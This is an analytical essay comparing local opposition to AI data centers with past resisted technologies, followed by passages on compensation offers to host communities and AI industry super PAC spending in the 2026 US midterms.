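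Shale gas is the closest of these cases to the AI buildout, because private companies wanted to build quickly at many sites and needed permission from state and local governments. They extract the gas by fracking, or pumping fluid underground to crack the rock. *Luddites, Deploying Junk Science and Scaremongering, Are Winning the Debate* (2026), by the opinion writer David Harsanyi, likens alarm about data centers to the earlier panic over fracking.

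American landowners often own the gas under their land, and a drilling company typically pays them a royalty of at least an eighth of the gas's value. Drilling therefore gave some of the people who lived with its noise and trucks a financial reason to support it. Neighbors without mineral rights lived with the same nuisance but received no royalties. In Denton, Texas, where many residents were in that position, about 59% of voters approved a fracking ban in November 2014. Six months later the state passed a law overriding the ban, an example of preemption, in which a higher level of government cancels the decisions of a lower one. In Mokyr's terms, Texas moved the decision from a popular vote to a designated body. Governor Greg Abbott, who signed that law, halted new grid connections for data centers in 2026, so a politician who overrides local opposition on one issue may side with it on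 another.

State preemption of local fracking limits didn't always last. Colorado's supreme court struck down local restrictions in 2016, but in 2019 the legislature gave local governments more control over drilling. Pennsylvania's supreme court threw out much of a state law that limited local zoning. In New York, the highest court upheld town bans in 2014, and Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration then banned fracking statewide, although many upstate landowners wanted the royalties. Vermont and Maryland also passed bans, but little or no drilling was at stake there.

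These bans redirected the industry without stopping it. Shale gas grew from about a twentieth of US natural gas production in 2005 to around half in 2015. European governments were much more willing to refuse fracking. France banned it in 2011, and England halted it in 2019 after drilling caused small earthquakes. The state owns the gas in both countries, so landowners would not have received royalties.

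### Nuclear power and Three Mile Island

The timing of reactor orders and cancellations doesn't fit well with the common claim that the accident at Three Mile Island ended the growth of American nuclear power. A reactor at the Pennsylvania power plant partly melted down in March 1979, but utilities had placed their last reactor order in 1978. They eventually canceled more than half of all the reactors they ordered, including every one ordered after 1973, and *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) found that 40% of the cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident.

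Koomey and Hultman (2011), in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, put more weight on slowing growth in demand. Electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, but after the oil shocks it grew by about 3%. Utilities normally keep 15–20% more capacity than they need at peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35% more. Interest rates then reached about 20%, which made it very expensive to borrow for a plant that would earn nothing for a decade. Companies had also started building many reactors with as little as a tenth of the design finished, so they had to make expensive changes during construction.

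The effects of protest are hard to separate from those of cost, because protest worked partly by raising costs. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how activists at the Diablo Canyon plant in California and the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire learned enough engineering and law to challenge each plant's specific faults. The Three Mile Island accident then brought stricter rules, which Koomey and Hultman agree made unfinished reactors slower and more expensive to build. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) go further in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, arguing that the accident halted the growth of the reactor fleet. But France, Germany and Britain also had rising costs and delays without a comparable accident. Most likely, weak demand ended new orders, while protest and the accident stopped some of the plants already under construction and made a revival harder.

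Local opposition helped keep the completed Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island from ever operating commercially. Lanouette's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* counted its completion, after 12 years and $4.2 billion, as what passed for success in the industry. But Suffolk County decided that it couldn't evacuate residents safely and refused to take part in an emergency plan, which the plant needed for its license. In 1989 the owner agreed with New York State to close the plant, and ratepayers covered much of the cost.

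Leicht's warning that an accident could do to AI what Three Mile Island did to nuclear power therefore needs qualifying. The Three Mile Island accident hit an industry that had already lost most of its customers. When demand for electricity rose again in the 2020s, the owner of the plant's undamaged reactor announced plans to restart it to supply Microsoft's data centers.

The world's nuclear industry stagnated too, although some countries kept building. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* counts 420 operating reactors in 1989 and 443 in 2019. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a case study by a group that researches the future of AI, estimates that some countries lose billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year by doing without nuclear power. If that is right, rich societies will sometimes give up a valuable technology for decades.

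### Supersonic airliners, modified crops and freeways

The American supersonic airliner was easier to stop because taxpayers were paying for most of it. In 1964 the government tested public tolerance by flying jets over Oklahoma City that produced more than 1,200 sonic booms in six months. About a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the noise. Opponents organized nationally, and many well-known economists called the plane a bad investment. President Nixon wanted to keep up with Britain, France and the Soviet Union, which were building their own, but the Senate voted 51 to 46 in March 1971 to end the funding.

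Britain, France and the Soviet Union gained little by going ahead with supersonic airliners. Only British Airways and Air France ran regular Concorde services, and the Soviet plane carried passengers for less than a year. Ordinary jets were slower but much cheaper. The United States also banned civilian supersonic flights over land in 1973, and the ban was still in place in 2025, when President Trump ordered regulators to repeal it.

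In Europe, opponents of genetically modified crops defeated private companies that had a working product. The European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004, after several member states announced that they would block approvals. Supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own brands. Farmers and seed companies stood to gain most from the crops, while shoppers saw a possible risk without a lower price or better taste in return. The United States, Canada and Argentina won a trade case against the EU in 2006, but the ruling changed little. In 2015 the EU let member states ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half did.

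Public opposition in Europe limited the growing of genetically modified crops much more than their use. European farms still depend on imported modified soy, which they feed to their animals in large amounts. A country that refused data centers could similarly run AI on computers abroad.

Opponents of American freeways stopped planned roads in some cities, even though the highway program had money and national support. The federal government paid 90% of the cost of interstate highways, so a city that refused one gave up a nearly free road. San Francisco's board of supervisors still canceled seven of ten planned freeways in 1959. In Massachusetts, Governor Francis Sargent temporarily halted most new highway construction around Boston in 1970 while the state studied the plans, then canceled the main routes two years later. Congress made refusal less costly in 1973 by letting cities spend the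 money on public transport instead.

Most of the planned highway network was built anyway. The routes went through many poor and Black neighborhoods, such as Rondo in St. Paul and Overtown in Miami. Residents there objected, and those who lost their homes had as much reason to resist as people in San Francisco, but they had less political influence.

### The conditions compared

| Technology | Who lost | Who could veto it | What the state wanted | Substitutes | Did rivals go ahead? | Outcome |
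|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | Neighbors, ratepayers | Regulators, courts, some states and counties | Federal support, some states opposed | Coal, gas, saving energy | Yes, including France | No new orders for 30 years; many plants kept running |
| US supersonic airliner | People under flight paths, taxpayers | Congress | President in favor, Congress split | Ordinary jets | Yes, with little gain | Canceled |
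| Modified crops in Europe | Shoppers who feared a risk, some farmers | Member states, supermarkets | Governments divided | Ordinary crops, imports | Yes, including the US | Little grown, much imported |
| US city freeways | Residents along the route | City boards, governors, courts | Federal support, cities divided | Existing roads, public transport | Yes, in other cities | Some canceled, most built |
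| Textile machines | Skilled workers | Parliament, which few workers could vote for | Industrial growth and order | Handwork, at higher cost | Britain was ahead | Machines spread |
| British railways | Landowners, canal and coach firms, poor tenants | Parliament | Growth, with landowners paid | Canals and coaches, much slower | Yes | Built quickly |
| US shale gas | Neighbors without mineral rights | States, sometimes towns | Most gas-rich states in favor | Coal, other gas | Few did | Boom, with a few state bans |

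Competition from rivals doesn't explain why opposition stopped some technologies and not others. Opponents stopped or stunted the four technologies even though other countries or cities went ahead with each of them. A rival's progress seems to matter only when falling behind is visibly expensive, which it wasn't for Americans when Britain and France built Concorde.

The outcome depended more on who held the veto. Opponents won where they controlled a body whose refusal was final, or nearly so. The Luddites controlled no such body, the state could overrule Denton's voters, and the railway companies paid the people who controlled the body that could refuse them. National support for a technology was not enough when a city or county had its own power to refuse it.

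The other clear difference is how the technologies were funded. The machines, railways and shale wells attracted private investors who expected large profits. Supersonic airliners and freeways needed public funds, and reactors needed ratepayers to cover their costs, so opponents could win by getting that money cut off. Modified crops are an exception because they were profitable where farmers could grow them, but European supermarkets could drop them without losing customers.

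Substitutes existed in every case, even for textile machines, but using them meant giving up little in the case of airliners and a great deal in the case of railways. This partly supports the argument by Barnett and colleagues that countries can restrict only technologies that have adequate substitutes. Europe's refusal to grow modified crops supports the argument less, because Europeans relied partly on importing those crops.

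Seven cases are too few to establish any of this firmly, because several conditions will seem to separate the groups by chance. The cases are also famous, and people remember dramatic victories and defeats better than projects that ended in compromise. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects only cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology because of harm to others, so it can show that restraint happens but not how often. Two of the halted technologies, supersonic airliners and American reactors in the 1970s, were poor investments whether or not anyone protested. Hindsight also makes the technologies that survived opposition look more inevitable than they did to a railway promoter in 1825.

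### Where AI stands on each condition

Frey notes that, unlike the Luddites, the people who stand to lose from AI have political rights. People who live near data centers fit Mokyr's description of people who organize easily, because they live close together and often know each other. Displaced office workers are more like the handloom weavers, scattered and with little experience of acting together.

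Opponents of data centers have as many veto points as opponents of freeways had, but each one is less effective. San Francisco could block a freeway because the route had to pass through the city, whereas a company that can't build a data center in one county can usually build in another, as gas companies moved from New York to Pennsylvania. States can also override counties that refuse data centers, just as they can override towns that ban fracking. A halt by a large state with cheap power and plenty of land would be much harder to avoid.

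The federal government supports the buildout. On August 31, 2026, President Trump defended data centers in a social media post and described communities that oppose them as wanting to be poor, according to *Why Is the AI-Era "Luddite Movement" Happening in America?* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). The federal government also strongly supported freeways and reactors, but its support didn't bind cities and counties. Mokyr (1992) found the same pattern in eighteenth-century Russia and Spain, where local authorities undid the modernizing policies of central governments.

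For most of what AI does, the substitute is human work, which is often slower and more expensive. In this respect, AI is more like textile machines than supersonic airliners. Rivals, especially China, are also going ahead with AI. The four halted technologies suggest that competition from rivals alone won't override local refusal, although only nuclear power had military importance close to AI's.

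AI most resembles the technologies that survived opposition in how companies pay for it. The largest firms are spending their own and their investors' money, so no single vote in Congress could end the buildout as one ended the supersonic airliner. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI is harder to restrain than nuclear power because a company can train and deploy a model within a year and may break even a few years later. That is fair for models, but a data center campus takes longer to build and to recover its cost.

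On balance, shale gas seems the best guide. It suggests that opposition will change where companies build and what they pay more than how much they build, and that a few states will refuse altogether. The main weakness of the comparison is that families with gas under their farms earned royalties from every well on their land, while most neighbors of a data center get at best a lower property tax bill or a better-funded school.

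Nuclear power would become the better precedent if demand for AI grew much more slowly than companies expect. They would then have excess capacity and expensive debt, as utilities did in 1975, and local opposition could end data center projects that had already lost their customers. Protesters would probably get credit for cancellations that investors would have made anyway.

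## Whether payments and cheaper power win local consent

Loudoun County, Virginia, is the best available test of whether lower taxes and better-funded schools can keep neighbors on the industry's side. Its more than 250 data centers have helped make it one of the richest counties in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Virginia county with 250 data centers begins to rein in building*. *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that the county expects $1.3 billion in tax revenue from them this year. Loudoun has about 440,000 residents, so the revenue comes to around $3,000 per person, or $9,000 per household, much more than if a campus paid its neighbors $5,000 per household.

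### Why Loudoun turned against new data centers

Even so, Loudoun's board voted in September 2026 to pause new applications. It delayed a vote on also halting 23 projects already in progress, according to Fitzgerald and Yurrita (2026), in *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal*.

Part of the explanation is the amount of construction. Cann (2026) reports in *'We've been screwed'* that Loudoun issued permits for more than 10 million square feet of data center space in 2025. Each new building adds noise and power lines, but the extra money matters less to a county that is already rich.

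The money is also hard for residents to see. Loudoun taxes homes at $0.805 per $100 of value and data center equipment at $4.15. But home values are rising, so the average homeowner's tax bill will still go up by about $141, Blue Ridge Leader reported. Homeowners notice that increase but not how much larger their bill would be without data centers. People overlook other tax relief in a similar way. In a 2008 survey, the political scientist Suzanne Mettler found that 60% of Americans who claimed the mortgage interest deduction said they had never used a government social program. Loudoun's cut in car taxes, worth about $352 on a $30,000 vehicle, is probably easier to notice.

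Loudoun County shows that depending on an industry for revenue does not guarantee local support for its growth. Mary Scott Nabers' *Loudoun County proposes $4.7B budget for schools, infrastructure* (2025) reports that data centers supplied 38% of the county's general fund revenue in March 2025. In the 2027 budget, they supply 45% of local taxes and 69% of the growth in those taxes, according to Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). The coalition, a civic group, wants the county to keep this dependence from rising and to use "excess" data center taxes to reduce debt. Existing data centers keep paying taxes when the county blocks new ones, so a halt reduces future revenue growth rather than current income.

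Loudoun County approved data centers for about two decades, and the revenue surely helped. But support declined as the industry and its payments grew, which is some evidence against the prediction that greater wealth will win more consent.

Virginia's tax exemption for data center equipment cost the state about $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, roughly a thousand times the original projection, according to the Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*. Lawmakers kept the exemption but added a tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centers, which should raise up to $600 million a year, according to Fairfax Connection's *$207B Virginia Budget with Landmark Data Center Tax*. A one-gigawatt campus running constantly would pay about $96 million a year, a little over 1% of its yearly cost. Some of the revenue will go to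 transit and schools in places with few data centers, which may please voters across the state but gives Loudoun less in return for the same nuisance.

### What companies promise and who can enforce it

Promises about electricity costs became common in 2026. In January, Microsoft promised to ask regulators for rates high enough to cover the full cost of the power plants and grid upgrades its AI data centers need, according to The Energy Mag's *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs* (2026). A week later, OpenAI promised that its Stargate sites would not raise local electricity prices. In Wisconsin, OpenAI said that it and its partners would underwrite all the required infrastructure investment, Bisnow reported. Many details of both companies' plans were unclear, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026).

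On November 5, two days after the elections, OpenAI published a broader framework, the National Community Compact, in *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*. Gioino (2026) writes in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it* that OpenAI will pay for the electricity and grid infrastructure of campuses it owns and operates, and will post financial guarantees before major spending begins. The guarantees would protect other customers if a utility bought equipment for a data center that never opened.

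The compact's power pledge covers only sites that OpenAI "owns and operates", which excludes much of its capacity because OpenAI rents it. In Pike County, Ohio, for example, OpenAI will lease a campus for 20 years from SB Energy, which will build, own and operate it. The pledge as worded would not apply there, though the project has its own community commitments, including two of $40 million each. The Saline campus has a similar arrangement.

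A published pledge is also not a contract. Whether a community can rely on a promise depends on where the company has put it:

| Form of the promise | Is it binding? | Who can enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Company pledge | Not by itself | Nobody, apart from customers and the press |
| Property or electricity tax | Yes, until lawmakers change it | County or state |
| Special electricity rate for data centers | Yes | State utility commission |
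| Community benefit agreement | Yes, if it is a contract with specific terms | The groups or governments that signed it |
| Court settlement, as in Saline | Yes | The court |
| Bond or money in escrow | Yes, and the money is already set aside | Whoever the terms name |

Special electricity rates are probably the most important of these for household bills. In July 2025, Ohio's regulators required new large data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay, for up to 12 years, for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, even if they use less. Microsoft's pledge would become enforceable in a similar way if regulators granted the rates Microsoft asks for.

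For other promises, the Federation of American Scientists' *Fair AI-Fueled Data Center Development for Communities* (2026) recommends community benefit agreements, contracts that a developer signs before construction, with numeric targets, secured money, independent monitoring and penalties. A promise of "good local jobs" is too vague because no court could determine whether the developer had broken it.

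### When an offer of money lowers support

The best-known evidence against paying for consent comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate for a nuclear waste repository. In 1993, shortly before a referendum, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked 305 residents whether they would accept the site, and 50.8% said yes. When they asked the same people again, adding that parliament would pay every resident several thousand francs a year, support fell to 24.6%. The size of the payment made no difference, and when the economists raised the offer, only one person who had refused the first one changed their mind. In a second survey, of 206 residents elsewhere, support fell from 41.0% to 27.4%, as Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) recounts.

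Frey and Oberholzer-Gee's explanation is that the money displaced a sense of civic duty. Frey and Jegen (2000), in *Motivation Crowding Theory*, express the idea as a formula:

dP/dE = (B<sub>PE</sub> − C<sub>PE</sub>) / (C<sub>PP</sub> − B<sub>PP</sub>)

Here P is how much a person cooperates and E is the size of the payment. B and C are the benefits and costs the person feels from cooperating, and the subscripts show how these change as P and E change. The bottom of the fraction is always positive, so the sign of the top determines whether paying more increases cooperation. Payment normally makes cooperating less costly, so C<sub>PE</sub> is negative and pushes cooperation up. But payment can also spoil the satisfaction of doing one's duty, which makes B<sub>PE</sub> negative too. If the second effect is larger, paying more reduces cooperation.

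This theory suggests that data center developers have less to fear than the Swiss result implies. Almost 90% of people in a recent Swiss survey agreed that Switzerland must dispose of its nuclear waste at home, according to The Swiss Times' *68 percent of those affected accept deep geological repository in Stadel ZH*. Few Americans feel a comparable duty to host servers for Amazon, so an offer of payment has little sense of duty to weaken. Frey and Jegen also argue that payments strengthen civic motives when people see them as supportive rather than controlling.

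Other studies of nuclear waste have produced conflicting findings on payment. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and found that yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition. People's views of the risk to future generations and their trust in the federal agency in charge mattered more. But in a randomized experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues found that economic incentives can help win consent. All of these studies asked about hypothetical offers, and people may reject a hypothetical payment to show what kind of person they are.

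When Wolfenschiessen actually voted, 63% agreed to host the company that would build and run the repository, according to *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*. But the surrounding canton also had a veto, and its voters rejected the project in 1995 by 52% to 48%, according to Migenda and Nold's *The Swiss Concept*. A developer that wins over a town can likewise be blocked by the state.

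The Swiss parliament abolished the cantons' veto over nuclear waste repositories in 2003. The government's current candidate site is near Stadel, north of Zurich, where 68% of affected residents accept the repository. The region expects about 800 million francs in compensation, according to The Swiss Times' *The most important questions and answers on the nuclear waste repository*. *Settlements and compensation*, from the industry group swissnuclear, presents this money as recognition of a service to the whole country. That may help, but some residents may have accepted the repository because they can no longer block it.

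### Wind farms and shared ownership

Research on wind farms is more relevant, because it covers real projects and milder harms. In 2010, Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen compared the Scottish island of Gigha, whose residents own their turbines, with nearby Kintyre, where companies own them. People on Gigha were more positive about wind power, though most people in both places supported it. Musall and Kuik (2011) found a similar difference between two German towns. A survey of 1,705 Americans living within five miles of a turbine found more favorable attitudes among those who received payments and among those who thought the planning process was fair. None of these comparisons proves that money or ownership changed anyone's mind, because people who already like wind power are more likely to buy turbines or lease land for them.

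Denmark tried to produce the same effect by law. From 2009, wind developers had to offer at least 20% of the shares in a project to local residents and compensate neighbors whose homes lost value. Jørgensen, Anker and Lassen (2020) found that these rules did little to win over opponents, some of whom saw the money as bribery. Danish residents could buy a minority share in a project that somebody else had planned, whereas Gigha's residents had chosen their project and controlled its income.

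Local ownership would be much harder to arrange for data centers. A 20% share of a $44 billion campus would cost $8.8 billion, or $220,000 for each household in a county of 40,000 households, so the company would have to give the shares away. The developer could afford to give away 1%, which would still be worth $11,000 per household, but none of the main offers made in 2026 included anything like it.

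### Which data center offers have worked

Offers have not been enough to win consent in several places. Voters in Sunbury, Ohio, where Amazon had proposed a $2 billion campus, banned large data centers in November 2026 with 79% in favor, Gioino reports. Voters in Trenton, Ohio, where Amazon is already building one, did the same with 80% in favor. Prince William County, Virginia, already gets substantial revenue from data centers, but its supervisors unanimously refused a campus of nearly 2,000 acres in July, according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026).

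Large investments have not kept the support of state leaders either. Greg Abbott welcomed a $40 billion Google investment in Texas in late 2025. Nine months later, he said data center companies had "dug their own grave", as quoted in *Leaders Pivoting on Data Centers Require More Than Roads, Water, and Power* (Sonnenfeld, Siegel and Henriques, 2026). OpenAI had written to him that month that AI infrastructure "should pay its own way" (Ruddarraju, 2026), but he still paused new grid connections.

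Fewer communities have clearly accepted a project because of concessions. Tract won a mayor's support for its second project near Phoenix, but it had also changed the site. Saline Township accepted $14 million only after the developer sued, so the payments may have made a defeat easier to accept rather than won the township's consent. The most encouraging result for developers is from Perry, Ohio, where 87% of voters chose conditions instead of a ban. Developers of very large data centers who want tax breaks there must post financial guarantees and meet noise limits. Gioino concludes that the midterms put a new price on the buildout. That fits Perry much better than Sunbury, where a large developer can't pay to get around the ban.

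### Public wealth funds and dividends

Payments to neighbors don't help people who lose office jobs elsewhere, so several proposals would give the whole public a share of AI's profits. In the 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, and taxing private land at the same rate. A national fund would distribute the proceeds, which Altman estimated could give every adult about $13,500 a year within a decade. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposed that AI companies sign contracts to give away part of their profits if those profits ever reached an extraordinary level, such as 1% of world output.

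The usual precedent is the Alaska Permanent Fund. Alaskans voted to create it in 1976, just before oil began to flow through the pipeline, and it receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties. It has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. Alaskans became attached to the dividend. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a proposal to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. After Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend by about half, the next governor won office promising to restore it.

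Alaskans can be loyal to the dividend without being loyal to oil companies, because the fund invests in shares, bonds and property around the world and residents get their checks whether or not anyone drills another well. Alaskans did reject higher oil taxes in 2020, by 58% to 42%, but the dividend may not explain the vote, since the state also depended on oil for jobs and public revenue and the industry spent heavily on the campaign. Research on cash payments in Uruguay found that recipients became 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favor the government that paid them. An AI dividend might therefore help the politicians who created it more than the companies that funded it. To create support for the buildout, the payment would have to rise and fall visibly with AI's profits, but then a crash in AI shares would cut everyone's check.

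Timing is a harder problem because an AI dividend large enough to replace wages could come only after AI had displaced many workers, whereas Alaska's fund existed before most of the oil money arrived. A fund that received a tenth of US AI GDP in 2025 could have paid each adult about $94. If AI GDP reached $3.7 trillion in 2028, the same share would pay about $1,400, similar to Alaska's dividend but far less than a lost salary.

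Giving people shares early would partly solve this, because they would already own something when the losses came. The federal government has started doing this on a small scale through "Trump accounts", which put $1,000 into American stock funds for each child born from 2025 to 2028. But the children generally can't withdraw the money until they turn 18, so it won't help parents who lose their jobs before then. The government also took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, but voters receive no payments from it.

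### When compensation is likely to work

Local control has the best support from experience, since people view the same payment differently when they could have refused the project. Gigha's residents chose their turbines, while the Danish rules offered money for projects that other people had planned. Early offers help for the same reason. A township that first hears about a community fund after a lawsuit has little left to decide.

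Binding terms matter most for harms that a company can measure and pay for, such as the cost of a substation. They are less useful against noise or the loss of farmland. The most doubtful condition is that the benefits be visible. Loudoun's experience suggests that people feel little gratitude for benefits they don't see, but the Swiss surveys suggest that an explicit cash offer can insult them. Lower electricity bills or a named school building may avoid both problems, though no study has compared such offers for data centers.

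Even a good offer seems to win consent for a particular project rather than for the industry's growth. If AI companies need ten times as many sites, they will have to win approval in towns where people have seen what happened in Loudoun, and some will have to return to places where residents already feel they have enough data centers. The companies can probably afford higher payments, but money alone is unlikely to end the resistance.

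## AI money in politics and the attempt to override state laws

A company that can't win over a county can try to influence the lawmakers who have power over that county. The 2026 midterms were the first large test of whether AI money could do this. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that these groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. That was a record for the industry, but it is very little next to the cost of the buildout. A one-gigawatt campus would lose that much in about five days of delay, based on an estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

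### Who is spending

The largest network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. It wants light regulation and a single national standard instead of differing state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. It supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission. In April 2026 it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Tech Influence Watch, a database run by the writer Molly White, later counted $75.8 million in its three super PACs. Some of the remaining money may be in an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

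Public First, which favors stronger safeguards, formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. It also has one super PAC for each party. Its chief backer is Anthropic, which gave $20 million to an affiliated nonprofit, Public First Action, in February 2026. Anthropic stipulated that the money could not be used on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. A restricted gift can still free other donations for campaigns, however. Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It doesn't disclose its donors, which Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found hard to reconcile with its calls for transparency from AI companies.

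Meta has its own committees for state elections, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one for California. The $79 million covers only congressional races, so it excludes what Meta and others spent on state races.

Both networks support some regulation, according to a CNBC article reposted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. They disagree most about whether a federal law should override state AI laws. Neither exists mainly to fight over data centers, and Anthropic needs new ones as much as OpenAI does, so a win for Public First would not be a defeat for the buildout.

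### The Bores race

The biggest fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. One candidate, state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, a New York law that sets safety rules for developers of the most advanced AI models. The two networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, by Sledge's count. Sataua gives a slightly higher total, with Public First spending about $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million to oppose him.

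Bores lost to Micah Lasher, so Leading the Future got the result it wanted while spending about half as much as its rival. But Lasher also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), so voters could not reject AI regulation by rejecting Bores. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million on the race, which makes it even harder to attribute the result to AI money.

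The defeat could still have been useful to the industry. Before the vote, White said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, and that the super PACs wanted to send a message to other candidates thinking of taking a side. Bores later argued that the spending had mostly drawn attention to AI as an issue.

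The message did not keep every politician away from AI regulation. Members of Congress had proposed three strong AI bills by early December. One came from Senator Adam Schiff, who has less reason to worry about a super PAC because he doesn't face voters again until 2030.

### The general election

The networks spent much less on contested seats after June. When Sledge analyzed AI super PACs' direct spending in late October, only 5% had gone to contested general election races. By then, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million in cash. Stan reports that it eventually spent about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

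Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centers. A more ordinary explanation is that primaries have fewer voters, so the same money can have more effect there, and that a group that wants allies in both parties has reason to avoid races that decide which party controls Congress.

The table shows ten of the larger sums AI groups spent on close races, using figures from Sataua and from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group outside the two main networks.

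| Race | Who spent | Amount | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | American Mission and Building the Future | $4.8 million | Elect Darline Graham (R) | Failed |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $1 million | Elect Mike Rogers (R) | Failed |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First | $960,000, in the primary | Elect Rhett Marques (R) | Failed |
| Florida 25th District | Public First | $857,000 | Elect Scott Singer (R) | Failed |
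| Florida 25th District | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Elect Jared Moskowitz (D) | Succeeded |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future | $810,000 | Elect Susan Collins (R) | Failed |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First | $600,000 | Defeat Gabe Evans (R) | Succeeded |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Elect Aaron Flint (R) | Failed |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future | $509,000, in the primary | Elect Laurie Buckhout (R) | Failed |
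| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $274,000 | Elect Pete Ricketts (R) | Succeeded |

Seven of the eight attempts to elect Republicans failed, and both attempts that favored Democrats succeeded. Party explains these results better than which AI network supported the candidate. In a year with a large swing to the Democrats, a few hundred thousand dollars was unlikely to save a Republican in a close seat.

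The same problem affects a figure in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Newsweek had rated members of Congress on their AI records, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters" of AI. But Republicans were generally much more favorable to data centers than Democrats, so the figure would mean more if Newsweek had compared it with the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats.

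South Carolina is the best evidence that AI money can hurt the candidate who receives it. The industry spent more on Graham than on any other candidate in a competitive general election race, and her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, ran ads calling her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won by about four points in a state that usually elects Republicans. Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas that night, though, so the ads may not have decided the race.

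### Crypto's losses and misleading win rates

Many accounts of the midterms combine AI money with money from the cryptocurrency industry. The widely quoted total of $250 million, from *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), covers both. About $170 million of it came from crypto, which leaves about $80 million for AI. The crypto industry also had the most expensive defeat. It spent $64 million trying to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, and Brown won.

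The results look quite different when crypto and AI spending are separated. By the morning after the election, White had counted $74.7 million of crypto and AI money on the losing side of competitive races. The Ohio race accounts for more than 85% of that. AI groups also lost most of their close races, but they had spent little on them.

The crypto industry's spending also shows why win rates mislead. Fairshake, its main super PAC network, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. About half of its money had gone to candidates who lost.

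Suppose, for example, that a super PAC spends $100,000 on each of 90 candidates who are certain to win, then spends $5 million on each of ten close races and loses them all. Its win rate is 90%, but 85% of its money has gone to losers. According to the CNBC article, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 picks won their primaries. That record should be read with the same caution, because it doesn't show how many of the 25 would have won anyway.

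Money for safe seats can still be useful to the donor, because a candidate who was sure to win may remember who helped and will probably be in Congress for years. Eth explains in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that the strategy was to give politicians a reason to side with the industry, by rewarding those who did and threatening those who didn't, and was never to persuade voters about AI. The strategy's success therefore depends on how lawmakers later vote, which election results can't show. But the threat is only as credible as the industry's record in races it tries hard to win, and that record got worse in November.

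### Why obscure questions favor lobbyists

Leading the Future's ads often avoided the subject of AI. American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas. The ad praised him as a "Trump conservative" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Gober won the nomination.

An industry can win this way as long as voters don't know or care what it wants in return. If a legislature is deciding how often outside auditors must inspect an AI company, few voters will hear of the vote, but the company will, and lawmakers may rely on its lobbyists to explain the subject. They can side with the company without losing votes at the next election. But when hundreds of residents come to a meeting about a data center, the same lawmakers risk losing votes, and a donation may not make up for them.

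Lobbyists can also benefit when Congress doesn't act. Eleven AI bills passed their House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). No member had to vote against a popular bill in public. But most bills in Congress die without reaching the floor, so the delay is weak evidence of the industry's influence.

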